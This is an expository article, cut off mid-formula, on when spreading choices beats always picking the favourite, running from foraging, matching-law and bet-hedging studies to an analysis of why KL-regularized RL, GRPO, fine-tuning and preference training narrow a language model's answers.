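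Thompson sampling can also explore too little if it treats old evidence as still valid. In *A Multiarmed Bandit Approach to Adaptive Water Quality Management*, Martin and Johnson (2020) tested three strategies by replaying, in order, records of household wastewater systems in Massachusetts. The best of the three types of system looked poor at first. Its first 33 installations released about 22 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, and the later ones about 11. (The apparent improvement came from how the data had been uploaded, but it made a useful test.) One strategy always chose the type most likely to be best, and it settled on inferior types. Thompson sampling sometimes did the same. The third strategy divided installations equally, which kept producing information about all three types but used too many of the inferior ones.

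Giving less weight to old results can help when the options' success rates drift. In simulations by Russo and colleagues, ordinary Thompson sampling became less effective over time, but a version that gradually discounted old results continued to do reasonably well.

### When rewards run out and return

A learner with nothing left to learn can still collect more reward by spreading its choices, if each visit uses up the reward available at an option. Experimenters study this with two kinds of reward schedule. On a variable-ratio schedule, an option gives a reward after a random number of tries, so staying away doesn't make the next try any more likely to be rewarded. On a variable-interval schedule, a reward becomes available after a random amount of time and stays available until the animal collects it.

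Suppose a pigeon pecks one of two keys every second. Whenever key A is empty, it has a 30% chance of refilling each second, and key B has a 10% chance. A pigeon that pecks only at A gets food on 30% of pecks. If it switches to B for every tenth peck, B has had ten chances to refill and holds food 65% of the time. A has also had an extra second to refill when the pigeon returns, so the pigeon gets food on about 36% of its pecks overall. If the keys instead gave food on a fixed 30% and 10% of pecks, as on variable-ratio schedules, the same switching would lower its success rate to 28%.

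In *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, Guo and Hermundstad (2025) worked out when the best way to divide visits also follows the matching law. In their model, each option is either full or empty, and a visit to a full option collects its reward. The forager divides a limited total number of visits between the options, visiting option i at random moments at an average rate pᵢ. If a visit to option i succeeds with probability Pᵢ, the forager collects rewards from it at a rate of pᵢPᵢ.

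The forager does best when its marginal gain, the extra reward per extra visit (the slope of pᵢPᵢ as pᵢ increases), is the same at every option. Otherwise, it could get more reward by moving visits from an option with a lower marginal gain to one with a higher marginal gain. The matching law instead requires the average success of a visit, Pᵢ, to be the same at every option. Both conditions can hold at once, depending on how the options refill.

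Guo and Hermundstad consider three ways that spreading choices can benefit a single learner, illustrated by a shop shelf, a pail left out in the rain and a beehive.

| Example | What starts the wait for the next reward | When the best division of visits follows the matching law |
|---|---|---|
| Shop shelf that a worker restocks when it is empty | Collecting the last reward | Whenever all options work this way |
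| Pail that fills when it rains | The previous refill, whatever the forager does | When refill times differ only in average speed |
| Beehive whose bees leave at every visit | The last visit, successful or not | When refill times differ only in average speed |

The mathematics is simplest for the shelf. If restocking takes an average time T, a visit succeeds with probability

P = 1 / (1 + pT),

and the marginal gain is

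1 / (1 + pT)² = P².

Two shelves with the same marginal gain therefore have the same success rate, so the best division of visits also follows the matching law. If a shopper can make one visit per minute, and two shelves take an average of 2 and 8 minutes to restock, she should make 80% of her visits to the faster shelf and 20% to the slower one. About 38% of her visits to each shelf will then succeed, compared with 33% if she went only to the faster one.

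The two conditions usually require different splits of visits when options refill in different ways. Suppose the forager divides one visit per minute between a shelf that takes 10 minutes to restock once emptied and a pail that fills every 10 minutes regardless. According to Guo and Hermundstad's formulas, it should make 61% of its visits to the shelf and 39% to the pail to collect the most. Its visits then succeed 14% of the time at the shelf and 25% at the pail. To follow the matching law, the forager would have to shift visits to the pail until both success rates were 18%. It would then collect about 1% less overall, because it was already catching 98% of the pail's refills and the pail would be empty on most of the extra visits.

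In this example, the best forager undermatches, visiting the more rewarding option less than the matching law predicts. The pail provides 53% of its rewards but gets only 39% of its visits. If the shelf restocked fast enough to become the more rewarding option, the best forager would overmatch. Visits to the pail would still succeed more often. Guo and Hermundstad found that which option has the higher success rate depends on how the options refill, not how fast.

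But the shelf, the pail and the beehive behave identically if an empty option is equally likely to refill at any moment, however long it has been empty, because restarting the wait then makes no difference. In that case, the best division of visits always follows the matching law. Many laboratory experiments use refills of this kind, so animals that match in them may be doing as well as any forager with fixed visiting rates can.

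Following the matching law can fall much further short of the best strategy when rewards are scarce. Guo and Hermundstad give an example with two options of the beehive type that refill slowly, where visiting one of them too often reduces the total collected from it. A forager that follows the matching law does this, while the best forager visits that option only as often as is productive and spends its remaining visits on the other. When options refill quickly, almost every visit succeeds and the two strategies are nearly the same.

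The best forager also accepts a lower average success rate at an option whose refill speed varies more than another's. The same is true if the speed is fixed but the forager is unsure what it is. Animals usually know less about poorer options because they visit them less, which Guo and Hermundstad suggest may help explain why undermatching is common. In *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation, based on monkeys whose reward rates changed without warning. They argue that the monkeys combined recent experience with a longer memory, which made them deviate from the matching law but helped them get more rewards.

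Guo and Hermundstad's forager can't time its visits or remember its last choice, although many animals can do both. Their model also assumes that rewards remain available until the forager collects them. In nature, food can rot or a rival can take it. If uncollected rewards vanished immediately, the options would become variable-ratio schedules, and the forager should visit only the best one.

Animals sometimes follow the matching law even when another strategy would earn more reward. Sakai and Fukai proved that this happens when a learner tries to maximize reward but ignores how its past choices affect its current rewards. In one example, option 1 always gives a reward if the previous choice was option 2, and never if it was option 1. Option 2 gives a reward 20% of the time after option 1 and 40% of the time after itself. A learner that compares average rewards settles on choosing option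 1 in 75% of trials, because both options then give a reward 25% of the time. Choosing option 1 on a random 25% of trials would earn an average of 0.45 rewards per trial, and alternating between the options would earn 0.6.

Matching may still be a useful shortcut. Kubanek and Snyder found that monkeys divided their choices almost exactly in proportion to the sizes of the rewards in a task where overmatching would have earned more. In *Matching provides efficient decisions*, Kubanek later simulated 9,000 choice situations with up to ten options each. Dividing effort in proportion to each option's apparent worth gave high returns after the learner evaluated the options only once, whereas maximizing needed repeated evaluations to find the best division.

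## When does spreading choices pay for a group or a population?

When several choosers want the same thing, the value of an option also depends on how many others have picked it. The best option for a lone forager can become the worst if every forager chooses it.

### How competitors divide themselves between patches

Suppose 30 foragers can feed at either of two patches. Food arrives at 2 items a minute at the rich patch and 1 item a minute at the poor one, and the foragers at each patch share its food equally. If all 30 feed at the rich patch, each gets about 0.07 items a minute. The first to move to the poor patch has it to itself and gets 1 item a minute, 15 times as much. If a second forager joins it, each of the two still gets half an item a minute.

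Foragers can gain by moving until 20 are at the rich patch and 10 are at the poor one. Each forager then gets 0.1 items a minute. A forager that moved to the poor patch would be one of 11 and get 0.091, while one that moved to the rich patch would be one of 21 and get 0.095. The ecologists Fretwell and Lucas named this arrangement the ideal free distribution in 1970. The foragers are "ideal" because they know which patch would give them the most, and "free" because they can enter either one without penalty. *Mean Field Games and Ideal Free Distribution* describes it as a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

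Self-interested foragers stop switching patches when they reach the 20/10 split, which matches the food supply. This split doesn't feed the group any better than most others, because the group gets all 3 items a minute as long as each patch has at least one forager and the foragers there can eat everything that arrives.

The foragers could get close to this balance without watching each other if each chose the rich patch with probability two-thirds. The number at the rich patch would then average 20 and usually fall within two or three of that. Spreading out benefits an individual only while the group is out of balance. Once the others follow the two-thirds rule, a single forager can expect about 0.1 items a minute whether it matches, always goes to the rich patch or always goes to the poor one.

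Competition also matters only if food is limited. Pleskac, Conradt and colleagues (2018), in *The ecology of competition*, point out that no ideal free distribution develops when there is plenty for everyone. Their human example of this distribution is fishing fleets, whose boats spread over the fishing grounds until the same effort brings in about the same catch everywhere.

### Harper's ducks

Harper (1982), in *Competitive Foraging in Mallards*, tested the theory on 33 free-living ducks in the Cambridge University Botanic Garden. Two people stood 20 metres apart and threw pieces of bread onto the lake at regular intervals. When one site received twice as much bread as the other, the theory predicted that a third of the flock, or 11 ducks, would go to the poorer site. Over 24 trials, the average number at that site came close to 11 within about 80 seconds and remained close to it. In individual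 trials, the number settled at between 8 and 13.

Few ducks had eaten anything by then, so they can't have compared the sites by sampling both. They seem to have watched how often bread landed. Harper checked this by throwing bread at the same rate at both sites but making the pieces at one site twice as heavy. The flock first split about evenly, then took around six minutes to shift to the split that the weight of bread predicted.

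Harper also considered whether each duck chose a site with probability equal to that site's share of the bread. If so, the number at the poorer site should vary from trial to trial like the number of heads in 33 tosses of a coin that lands heads a third of the time. The results fitted this pattern in November and January but not in December. That month, four dominant ducks usually fed together, and the others seem to have avoided them. The poorer site had an average of 9 ducks when the four were there and 14 when they were at the richer one.

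The dominant birds also violated the theory's assumption that all birds at a patch do equally well. In trials with only one feeding site, six ducks took nearly 60% of the bread. The flock still divided roughly as predicted, even though some ducks ate far more than others.

### Why the richer patch has too few visitors

Most groups of animals have fewer members at the richer patch than predicted. *A systematic error in tests of ideal free theory* (Earn and Johnstone, 1997) compiled 15 results from two-patch experiments, and in every one the richer patch had less than its share of animals. Harper's ducks had 1.91 at the richer site for each one at the poorer, close to the predicted 2. In an experiment with gobies, a small fish, the richer patch had 8 times the food but less than 4 times the fish.

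Earn and Johnstone argue that part of this gap comes from how researchers calculate the prediction. Suppose two patches supply an average of 2 items and 1 item a minute, and each supply fluctuates independently, spending half its time 50% above its average and half 50% below. If the foragers adjust perfectly, the rich patch will hold 67% of them when both supplies are high or both are low, 86% when only its own supply is high, and 40% when only the other patch's supply is high. This averages 65%, slightly below the 67% predicted from the average supplies. By Earn and Johnstone's figures, such fluctuations could account for more than half of the shortfall in 6 of the 15 results.

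One possible explanation for the rest, suggested in *Movement between patches, unequal competitors and the ideal free distribution*, is that animals sometimes move for reasons other than food, even after the group has reached a balance. If every animal is equally likely to move, more will leave the crowded patch than arrive there. Another proposal is that animals have lasting differences in personality. *Details matter when modelling the effects of animal personality* (Netz, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) disputes the simulation behind that proposal, partly because it found faults in how the simulation was built.

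### When a rival copies the player

People can also learn to match or maximize depending on how a competitor behaves. In *Of matchers and maximizers*, Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015) had participants choose repeatedly between two options while competing with a computer. For some participants, the computer tended to imitate their choices, which made matching the best strategy. For others, its choices did not depend on theirs, which made maximizing best. Both groups eventually learned the best strategy, whether or not they had been told the odds. The learning models that best described their choices included a tendency to avoid the competitor.

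A simple game shows how imitation can make matching pay. On each round, a dollar appears at option A with probability 0.7 and otherwise at option B. A player who finds it alone keeps it, and two players at the same option split it. If the player chooses A with probability q and the computer copies that proportion, the player's expected winnings are

0.7q(1 − q/2) + 0.3(1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)/2).

The slope of this expression is 0.7 − q, so winnings are highest when q is 0.7. The player then earns 39.5 cents a round. If she always chose A, she would earn only 35 cents, because the copier would also always choose A and take half of the winnings.

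If the computer's choices don't depend on hers, she should always choose A. Even if the computer always chooses A too, A pays her 35 cents on average, while B pays at most 30. Two people playing this game independently would both always choose A. They would earn less than two matchers because nobody would collect the money at B, but neither could gain by switching alone. In a larger crowd where everyone chose A, one person could gain by switching to B.

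### Shared risks and bet-hedging

In the next example, an individual always has better prospects if it makes the popular choice, but its descendants will die out if they all make that choice. Biologists use the term bet-hedging for behaviour that varies across a lineage so that no single bad season can destroy the whole lineage.

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, imagine animals that must nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Each generation has a 75% chance of sun and a 25% chance of rain. In sun, a valley nest produces three offspring, and a plateau nest produces none because of the heat. In rain, a valley nest floods and produces none, while a plateau nest produces three. An animal can expect 2.25 offspring in the valley and 0.75 on the plateau, so the valley is the better choice for an individual.

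Now consider a large lineage in which each animal nests in the valley with probability f and passes this tendency on to its offspring. A sunny generation multiplies the lineage by 3f, and a rainy one multiplies it by 3(1 − f). Over a long period, about three-quarters of generations will be sunny, so the average growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

log 3 + 0.75 log f + 0.25 log(1 − f).

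The slope, 0.75/f − 0.25/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.75. Apart from the constant log 3, the quantity being maximized is the expected logarithmic score of a forecaster who gives sun a probability of f, so f = 0.75 is best in both cases. The table compares five lineages.

| Share nesting in the valley | Expected offspring per animal | Long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.05 | 0.85 |
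| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 0 |

The lineage that always nests in the valley has the most offspring on average because of the rare cases in which it survives. It has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of surviving 25 generations, but if it does, it will have tripled in every generation.

Brennan and Lo simulated these five types, starting with ten animals of each. The always-valley type grew to almost 16 million in 13 generations and died out in the next. The 75% type had only about 31,000 members at that point but reached 174 million by generation 25, far more than any other. It was also lucky, since its growth from one generation to the next shows that it had only about three rainy generations, when six would be typical. The growth also shows that the weather was not the same for every type.

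The benefit of bet-hedging depends on all the animals in a lineage sharing the same weather. If each nest had its own weather, about 75% of nests in a large always-valley population would succeed each generation. The population would then reliably multiply by about 2.25, faster than any mixture, so spreading choices would only slow its growth.

Exact matching also depends on the wrong choice producing nothing. If a badly placed nest still produced half an offspring on average, the best share in the valley would rise to 85%. If it produced one offspring, the whole lineage should nest in the valley. An animal that knew the weather in advance would have no reason to hedge.

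Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize*, looked for signs of this kind of selection in human behaviour. In 200 trials, they asked 82 people to guess which of two film stars would appear on a screen, with 70/30 odds. A right guess earned two virtual dollars, while a wrong guess earned nothing for some participants and one dollar for the rest. Maximizing would have earned the most in both versions. But if the payments were offspring in a shared environment, a population would grow fastest by matching in the first version and by maximizing in the second.

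Participants randomized more when a wrong guess earned nothing. Ordinary incentives should have had the opposite effect, because each mistake cost twice as much in that version. However, the difference need not come from an evolved response to shared risk. Lo and colleagues also found that people who thought they had discovered a pattern randomized more, and higher stakes may have made people search harder for one.

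### Proportional betting

The nesting formula also applies to a gambler who stakes all her money on every round. Suppose she divides it between sun and rain, and each dollar on the right outcome returns three dollars. If she puts 75% on sun, she ends the round with 2.25 times her money after sun and 0.75 times after rain. In the long run, her money grows faster with this split than with any other. This strategy is called proportional or Kelly betting, after John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher who published the idea in 1956.

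The best split is the same whether every winning dollar returns two dollars or ten, because the payout only changes the constant in the formula. This assumes that she bets all her money. If the odds were poor enough, she would do better to keep some back.

Spreading her bets is worthwhile because each round multiplies the money left from the last one. If she instead bet one new dollar each round and set her winnings aside, the results would add up, and she should put the whole dollar on sun every time. A loss would cost her a dollar without reducing her later bets. Results also add up in the light game, so proportional betting gives no reason to match there.

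### Opponents who exploit predictability

In one version of matching pennies, two players each choose left or right. The Matcher wins if they choose the same side, and the Mismatcher wins if they don't. If the Matcher goes right 60% of the time, a Mismatcher who notices can always go left and win 60% of the rounds. A Matcher who goes right half the time, at random, wins half the rounds no matter what the opponent does. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

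The randomness matters as much as the proportions. A player who strictly alternates between left and right also chooses each side half the time, but an opponent who spots the pattern can beat her in every round.

Unequal prizes for one player should change only the other player's mix, as in the version that Foster gave to language models. Suppose the Matcher gets three times as much for matching on the left as on the right. If the Mismatcher goes right 75% of the time, left and right are worth the same to the Matcher, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. If the Mismatcher used any other mix, the Matcher could gain by favouring one side.

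In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had six chimpanzees play three versions of this game on touch screens, in mother-and-offspring pairs, for cubes of apple. Only the Matcher's prizes changed between versions, but theory predicts that only the Mismatcher will adjust, going right on 50%, 75% and 80% of trials. The chimpanzees in that role went right on 50%, 73% and 79%.

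In the third version, the chimpanzees' choice rates were about 2 percentage points from equilibrium on average. Two groups of people, students in Japan and villagers in Guinea, were about 13 points away. The chimpanzees had more practice, but they were still closer to equilibrium when Martin and colleagues compared only the first 400 trials.

The chimpanzees' overall proportions nearly matched the equilibrium, but their individual choices were not random. A learning model, in which each player responds to the opponent's recent choices, predicted the chimpanzees' choices better than the people's. This analysis left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which an animal kept pressing one side. An opponent using such a model might have been able to exploit the chimpanzees. Players who keep adjusting to each other can apparently produce equilibrium proportions on average even if both are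 predictable.

Randomizing is also a cautious strategy, since it gives up the chance to exploit a weaker opponent. Against a Mismatcher who goes left 60% of the time, a Matcher who always goes left wins 60% of rounds, compared with 50% for one who randomizes. Kikumoto and Mayr, in *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, predicted that people switch between the two approaches, acting on their beliefs about the opponent's strategy while they are winning and making choices that depend less on earlier rounds at other times.

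### Groups that match and members that don't

A group of foragers, like a group of players in the light game, can match even if none of its members does. If 20 of the 30 foragers always go to the rich patch and the other 10 always go to the poor one, the group divides in the same ratio as the food. Pleskac and colleagues therefore distinguish the ideal free distribution, which describes a group, from the matching law, which describes an individual. Variation in the totals from trial to trial can be a clue to what the members are doing. If 22 of Harper's ducks had always chosen the richer site and the other 11 had always chosen the poorer one, the flock would have split the same way in every trial.

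Whether a group can spread its choices by having each member always make the same choice depends on why spreading helps. Fixed choices work well for foragers sharing food. In the nesting example, an animal can have a fixed preference for the valley or the plateau, but its offspring must not all inherit it. Otherwise, the first rain would kill the valley animals and the next sun would kill the rest. In matching pennies, a population in which half the players always go left and half always go right is safe only if opponents can't recognize individual players, because anyone who met the same player twice could predict that player's choice.

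Conversely, individuals can all match probabilities while the group ends up in one place. In *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching*, Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2011) modelled sticklebacks choosing, one after another, between two identical refuges. In the model, each fish uses the choices of earlier fish to estimate the probability that each refuge is the better one, and chooses each refuge with that probability.

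Suppose every fish assumes that the others are twice as likely to pick the better refuge as the worse one. After the first fish goes left, the second will go left with probability 2/3. This probability rises to 4/5 for the next fish if the first two have both gone left, and to 8/9 if the first three have. A group of eight has about a 42% chance of all ending up on one side, compared with less than 1% if the fish ignored each other. Real sticklebacks in the experiments that Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja used also tended to end up together. If food had been limited, this would have been a poor result for most of them, even though each had followed a matching rule.

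### The conditions under which spreading pays

Six conditions can make it worse for a learner, group or lineage to choose the same favourite every time. Each has limits.

| Condition | Why always choosing the favourite does worse | When spreading doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden feedback | The learner sees only the results of what it picks and may never discover a better option | The learner already knows the odds, sees every result anyway, or has too few choices left to use what it learns |
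| Change | An option that used to be worse may have improved | Conditions change so fast that new information is soon useless |
| Depletion | Repeated visits leave the favourite empty while rewards build up elsewhere | Rewards don't run out, or disappear if nobody collects them |
| Rivalry | Too many competitors share the favourite's rewards | There is enough for everyone, or others have already spread out |
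| Shared risk | One bad event hits everyone who made the same choice, and later growth depends on what is left | Risks are independent, gains add up instead of multiplying, or the favourite is still good enough in bad times |
| An exploiting opponent | The opponent can predict the choice and counter it | The opponent doesn't respond, or is easier to exploit than to hide from |

Matching choices to the frequency of outcomes is the best policy for the nesting animals and for a gambler who stakes everything, but in other cases where spreading choices helps, it is often the wrong way to spread them. In matching pennies, the right proportions depend on the opponent's payoffs, and for a lone learner they depend on what is still worth finding out.

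If none of the six conditions holds, a chooser who wants the highest average reward should maximize. This can be true of an individual even when its group benefits from variety. In the nesting example, each animal can expect more offspring if it nests in the valley, but the lineage still needs some animals to nest on the plateau.

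## Why does post-training push a model towards one answer?

In reinforcement learning, a grader usually scores each reply on its own, so a model earns the highest average reward by always giving the reply that scores best. A KL penalty counteracts this, but how much variety remains depends on the strength of the penalty, small differences in reward and chance during training. Fine-tuning on examples and on people's preferences can also narrow a model's answers.

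### The best distribution under a KL penalty

RL with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the model's distribution, π, and the reference model's distribution, π_ref. The distribution with the highest total is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where R(y) is the reward for reply y. To compute it, multiply each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that raising the penalized reward is the same as reducing the KL divergence between the model and π*. This kind of RL therefore has a target distribution, and the question is how varied that target is.

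GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, answer this by looking at the odds between two replies, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β).

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If both earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the best split is still 60/40, whatever the value of β. If A's reward is higher by 0.1 and β is 0.1, the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to about 4.1, a split of about 80/20. If β is 0.01, A becomes about 33,000 times as likely as B. If β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the odds exceed 10⁴³ to 1.

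If B is the answer with the extra 0.1, the two answers are equally likely when β is about 0.25, and B is more likely only when the penalty is weaker than that. A very strong penalty leaves the reference model's probabilities unchanged, while a very weak one produces a model that maximizes reward, even if the best reply is only slightly better than the next.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can lose variety because its training succeeded. Their cases also include some where correct answers earn equal rewards but the reference model strongly prefers one of them. If the reference split is 95/5, the optimal split is also 95/5, whatever the value of β. In that case, however, training leaves the variety among the correct answers unchanged.

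*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every reply the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probability does stay above zero, but a reply with a probability of 1 in 33,000 will almost never appear in ten samples.

### Why a forward-KL penalty need not help

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the replies of the model in training. A forward-KL penalty averages over the reference model's replies instead, so it is large when the model in training gives very low probability to replies the reference model often produces. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering", which suggests that switching to forward KL would preserve variety.

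GX-Chen and colleagues point out that these descriptions apply when a model is too simple to fit its target. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL puts the curve over one peak and forward KL stretches it across both. A flexible model can fit both peaks with either measure, so the shape of the target matters more. With a forward-KL penalty, the best distribution is

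π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the odds between two answers unchanged. The table shows what happens to B in the 60/40 example when A's reward is 0.1 higher.

| β | B's share with a reverse-KL penalty | B's share with a forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 23% |
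| 0.01 | 0.003% | 4% |
| 0.001 | Effectively 0 | 0.4% |

Forward KL is gentler, but at the lowest setting B still appears in only about 1 reply in 250.

### What the formula predicts for right-or-wrong rewards

In RLVR, a correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Without a KL penalty, any model that gives only correct answers gets the maximum average reward of 1. A model that always repeats one correct answer therefore scores the same as a model that gives a hundred different correct ones.

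Dymetman proves that a KL penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the best distribution approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. If a base model gives two correct answers, A and B, 50% and 30% of the time, and a wrong answer, C, 20% of the time, the limit is 62.5% A and 37.5% B. The model would then always be right, and A and B would keep their original odds of 5 to 3.

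Training often doesn't reach the distribution the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and rewarded either number equally as long as the format was right. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. With the ordinary reward, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The formula can't account for the runs that settled on 2, because it never reverses which of two equally rewarded answers is more likely. The outcome must therefore depend partly on how the model changes during training.

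### How the commoner of two correct answers pulls ahead

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) study a simplified learner with one adjustable score for each possible answer. An answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. They prove that when training follows the gradient of the average reward, each score changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the current average reward.

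In the example with answers A, B and C, the average reward is 0.8 at the start, which gives the following updates.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

Answers A and B are equally good, but A's score rises faster because the model gives A more often. This widens A's lead in probability, so its next update is even larger compared with B's.

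Sinha and colleagues trained a learner to move across a grid with two goals that gave the same reward. There were 35 paths to one goal and 7 to the other. The learner found both goals early in training but ended up going to the goal with 35 paths nearly every time, even with a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. A bonus that made all 42 paths equally likely would have sent it there 83% of the time. Language models may face a similar imbalance, since some answers can be worded in many more ways than others.

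### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable for any learner of this kind that maximizes average reward, even when all rewards are equal. Their equation supports a narrower claim, because when every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and no score changes. If A and B both earn a reward of 1, A's score can rise faster than B's only while the model still sometimes gives a worse answer, which keeps the average reward below 1.

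The drift also slows as the wrong answers disappear. Solving the equation for the example gives these shares.

| Stage of training | A | B | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| When C has fallen to 1% | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| When C has fallen to 0.1% | 90.4% | 9.5% | 0.1% |

Reaching the last row takes about nine times as long as reaching the second. B's share would approach zero if training never stopped, but real training runs end. The amount of variety lost as B declines therefore depends on how long developers keep training after the model has stopped making most of its mistakes.

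A KL penalty changes the result more fundamentally. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds with a penalty as long as the objective is still average reward, but adding a penalty changes the objective. In effect, it subtracts β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each reply's reward, so an answer that has become more likely than it was under the reference model gets less reward than one that hasn't. In the ideal version of the example, any β above zero would eventually bring A and B back to odds of 5 to 3, but with a very small β, undoing the early drift could take a long time.

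The result also depends on how the learner turns gradients into updates. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use equations from evolutionary biology in which an answer's probability grows by a percentage equal to its advantage. A and B have the same advantage, so their probabilities grow by the same percentage and keep their 5 to 3 ratio while C disappears. They apply this analysis to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method that samples several replies to each prompt and calculates each reply's advantage relative to the group average. The two papers thus differ on whether A gains on B under ideal conditions. Neither set of equations fully describes a real language model, in which changing the weights to favour one reply also changes the probabilities of many others.

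### What sampling noise adds

In practice, training estimates the average reward from a limited number of sampled replies. Even if three correct answers are equally likely, a batch of 16 replies might contain six copies of one, four of another and three of the third. The next update reinforces the first answer most strongly, which makes it more likely to appear in the next batch.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports a small simulation of GRPO with three correct outputs and no KL penalty. When all outputs started with the same probability, GRPO still settled on one correct output, and chance determined which. When one correct output started with a higher probability than the others, GRPO settled on that one.

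Rare correct answers are especially likely to be lost. A correct answer with a probability of 1% has about a 15% chance of appearing in a batch of 16 samples. When it doesn't appear, training does not directly raise its probability, and it tends to lose probability to the correct answers that did appear. It is then even less likely to be sampled, and Lochab and colleagues consider it unlikely to recover once it becomes rare enough.

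*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the chance loss of correct answers to genetic drift, in which a gene variant can spread or die out by luck even if it doesn't affect survival. According to the paper, the random fluctuations shrink in proportion to the square root of the number of replies per prompt, so sampling four times as many replies halves them. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also attribute GRPO's loss of correct answers to noise, since nothing in their ideal equations restores the original odds after a chance shift.

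Sampling noise can keep reducing the variety of a model's answers after it has stopped making mistakes. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used policy gradient, a basic RL method, to train a very small language model to write routes between points in a network. The routes kept becoming less varied after the model reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. They prove that, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, each round of this method is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the correct routes the model has just produced. The model therefore keeps learning from its own samples, including their chance imbalances. Adding a KL penalty preserved more variety but lowered accuracy.

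GRPO removes this source of drift. If every reply in a group is correct, none is better than average, so the rewards produce no update. A group with both correct and incorrect replies can still change the relative probabilities of the correct ones.

### Why one answer can be easier to learn than many

Dymetman offers another explanation, based on what a model can represent. A model can learn to give one correct reply by memorizing which token comes next at each step. Reproducing all the correct replies in their original proportions may require it to coordinate choices that are far apart in the text.

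Dymetman's example uses strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A string is correct if its first and last digits are the same, which is true of nine of the 27 possible strings. The model being trained predicts the last digit from the middle digit alone, so it can't check the rule directly. When β was 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating the previous digit. When β was 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

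The model's limited view explains why it stopped producing most of the correct strings, but not why it also stopped producing 111 and 222. A model that can start with any digit and then repeats it is always correct and can stay closer to the base model than one that always writes 000. It would therefore earn a higher penalized reward, so training must have missed this solution. Dymetman found a similar collapse in a model that could see both earlier digits and could represent the ideal distribution. Starting training from a solution found with a moderate penalty, instead of from the base model, substantially reduced the problem.

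### Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match its examples. If a few teachers wrote all the examples and answered a certain kind of question in the same way, a model that matches them perfectly will do so too, even if the base model could answer in many other ways.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a model that mixes an old behaviour and a new one. In the simplest case, the two never produce the same output. If the old behaviour has weight w and all the fine-tuning examples show the new one, the training loss includes the term

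log(1 / (1 − w)).

If none of the fine-tuning examples show the old behaviour, the loss falls steadily as the model gives that behaviour less weight, w, and reaches zero only when w is zero. The old behaviour disappears even if the model had learned it perfectly, because keeping it does not reduce the loss on these examples. If 10% of the examples show the old behaviour, the best value of w is 10%.

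Fine-tuning can increase variety as well as reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias towards collapse. The fine-tuned models' outputs were less varied than the target data in some cases and more varied in others, depending on the model and the dataset.

### How preference training turns a majority into near certainty

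In preference training, a common assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their rewards:

1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often. When β is 1, the formula for π* gives a 70/30 split, so the model matches the raters. When β is 0.1, the odds of A are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, and the preference of the other 30% has almost no effect on the model's output. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar note that earlier researchers called this problem "preference collapse".

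The same calculation applies to DPO, which skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal solution. For each pair of replies, DPO minimizes

−log(1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))),

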